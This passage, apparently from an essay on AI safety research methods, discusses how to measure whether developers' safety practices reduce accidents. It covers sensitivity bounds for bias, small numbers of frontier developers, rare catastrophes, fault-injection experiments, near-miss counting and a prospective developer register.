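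If being on the list is associated with higher risk in both groups, or with lower risk in both, only one of the two terms counts. The required value then rises to 5.0, or 2.6 for the lower end of the interval. Devices missing from the list are therefore unlikely to explain all of the 2.8. This doesn't show that the 2.8 is a causal effect, because the method assumes no confounding or measurement error, and hardware may well be a confounder here. *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds* (2020) extends the approach to cover selection bias, confounding and measurement error together.

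The formula is less reassuring about survivorship. A recalled device stays on the FDA's list, so selection has to work through some other feature. But when accidents close companies, the feature that drives selection is the accident itself, so r is unlimited and the possible bias depends only on how strongly accidents affect closure. Smith and VanderWeele also stress that their formula gives the largest bias the associations could cause, and that the real bias may be much smaller.

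### Too few developers and no disasters yet

These methods all need enough cases to compare, and only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models. Suppose there are ten, and five use some practice. Three of the non-users have a serious accident and none of the users do. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.17, so even this large difference could easily be chance. Each developer whose record is missing would also widen the worst-case range by 20 percentage points.

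The leading developers also tend to use similar practices, partly because the law requires some of these practices. If nine of ten developers use a practice, the strongest possible evidence for it would be that the only developer not using it had the only accident, which gives a p-value of 0.10. The real evidence is probably weaker, because the companies hire each other's staff and copy each other's methods, so their results aren't independent. Comparing how thoroughly developers carry out a practice would give more variation, if outsiders could measure it.

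The outcomes that matter most are catastrophes, which may never have happened. Five years without a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety. If the chance of one somewhere in the industry were 45% a year, there would still be a 5% chance of getting through five years without any. When neither users nor non-users of a practice have had a catastrophe, the odds ratio is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero.

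Waiting for more data isn't realistic either. To have an 80% chance of detecting a practice that halves a yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%, a study would need about 4,700 years of operation in each group, which would take five developers per group more than 900 years. The worst outcomes might also never appear in a dataset, because a catastrophe that ended AI research would leave nobody to record it.

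### Experiments on one step at a time

Researchers who can't observe whether a practice prevents disasters may be able to test one of the steps through which it is supposed to work. Testing before release, for example, can prevent an accident only if testers find a dangerous fault and the developer then fixes it. Researchers could hide known faults in 200 models, assign a testing method to half of them at random, and count the faults that testers find. This study wouldn't depend on any company having an accident, and its data would include every hidden fault that testers missed.

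Suppose that testers find 70 of 100 faults with the method and 40 without it, and that developers fix 80% of what testers find. The method then removes an extra 24 of every 100 faults of this kind. If between 10% and 90% of serious accidents come from such faults, we can conclude only that the method prevents between 2% and 22% of serious accidents, even though the experiment measures detection precisely.

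Experiments have selection problems too. Researchers can hide only the kinds of faults they have thought of, and can study only the models that developers publish or agree to share. Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash had a similar limit, because the engineers who revised the software had already seen how the old version failed.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Near misses are useful because there are more of them than accidents. If one group of developers has 30 near misses and an equally busy group has 60, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. One accident in one group and none in the other would be very weak evidence that the groups differ.

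Whether a dangerous event counts as a near miss depends partly on whether the safeguards worked. Suppose that users and non-users of a last-minute safeguard, such as an automatic shutdown, each have 100 dangerous events. Non-users have 50 accidents and 50 near misses, while users have 10 accidents and 90 near misses. A researcher who counted only near misses would find 80% more of them among users and might conclude that the safeguard was dangerous. Researchers can avoid this mistake by recording all dangerous events and calculating the share that caused harm.

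The returning bombers that Wald studied were also near misses, and the bullet holes in them were, on their own, a poor guide to where a hit was deadly. Similarly, the faults that AI developers most often catch and survive may not be the ones that would cause a catastrophe. A practice could halve the number of minor incidents without affecting severe ones.

A comparison between companies would also need to account for how hard each looks for near misses. It would be safer to compare a single developer before and after it adopts a practice, provided its monitoring and the use of its systems stay the same.

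### Registering developers before the outcome

Many gaps in the data exist because researchers start looking after companies have closed. A prospective register would list every developer when it starts work, record its safety practices with dates, and follow it until it closes. A company that closed would have to file a final report on its accidents. If the company were sold, the buyer would take over that duty.

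Even an imperfect register could narrow the range considerably in Case B. Suppose that nine in ten of the closed developers file an accurate final report, whatever their record. The researcher then lacks information on only 11 users and 12 non-users. Accident rates lie between 9.6% and 11.8% for users and between 27.6% and 30% for non-users, so the reduction is between 15.8 and 20.4 points. The range shrinks from 46 points to less than five, without any assumption about the companies that didn't report.

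The register has to include developers before they release a model, because otherwise it will miss the models that they test and hold back. A threshold based on computing power would exclude the more efficient developers, and a national register would miss companies that move abroad. Companies that expect trouble have the most reason to avoid registering. Those that do register may become more careful because somebody is watching, and the register would then describe them better than it describes unregistered developers.

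A complete register also wouldn't fix confounding or create more frontier developers. Including smaller companies would provide more cases, but a practice may work differently there. Registering each model separately would help, although ten models from one company are not ten independent tests of its practices. The register would be most informative if a regulator phased in a new requirement, choosing at random when each developer became subject to it. Researchers could then compare near misses and test results between developers already covered and those still waiting, and the register would record any that had closed.
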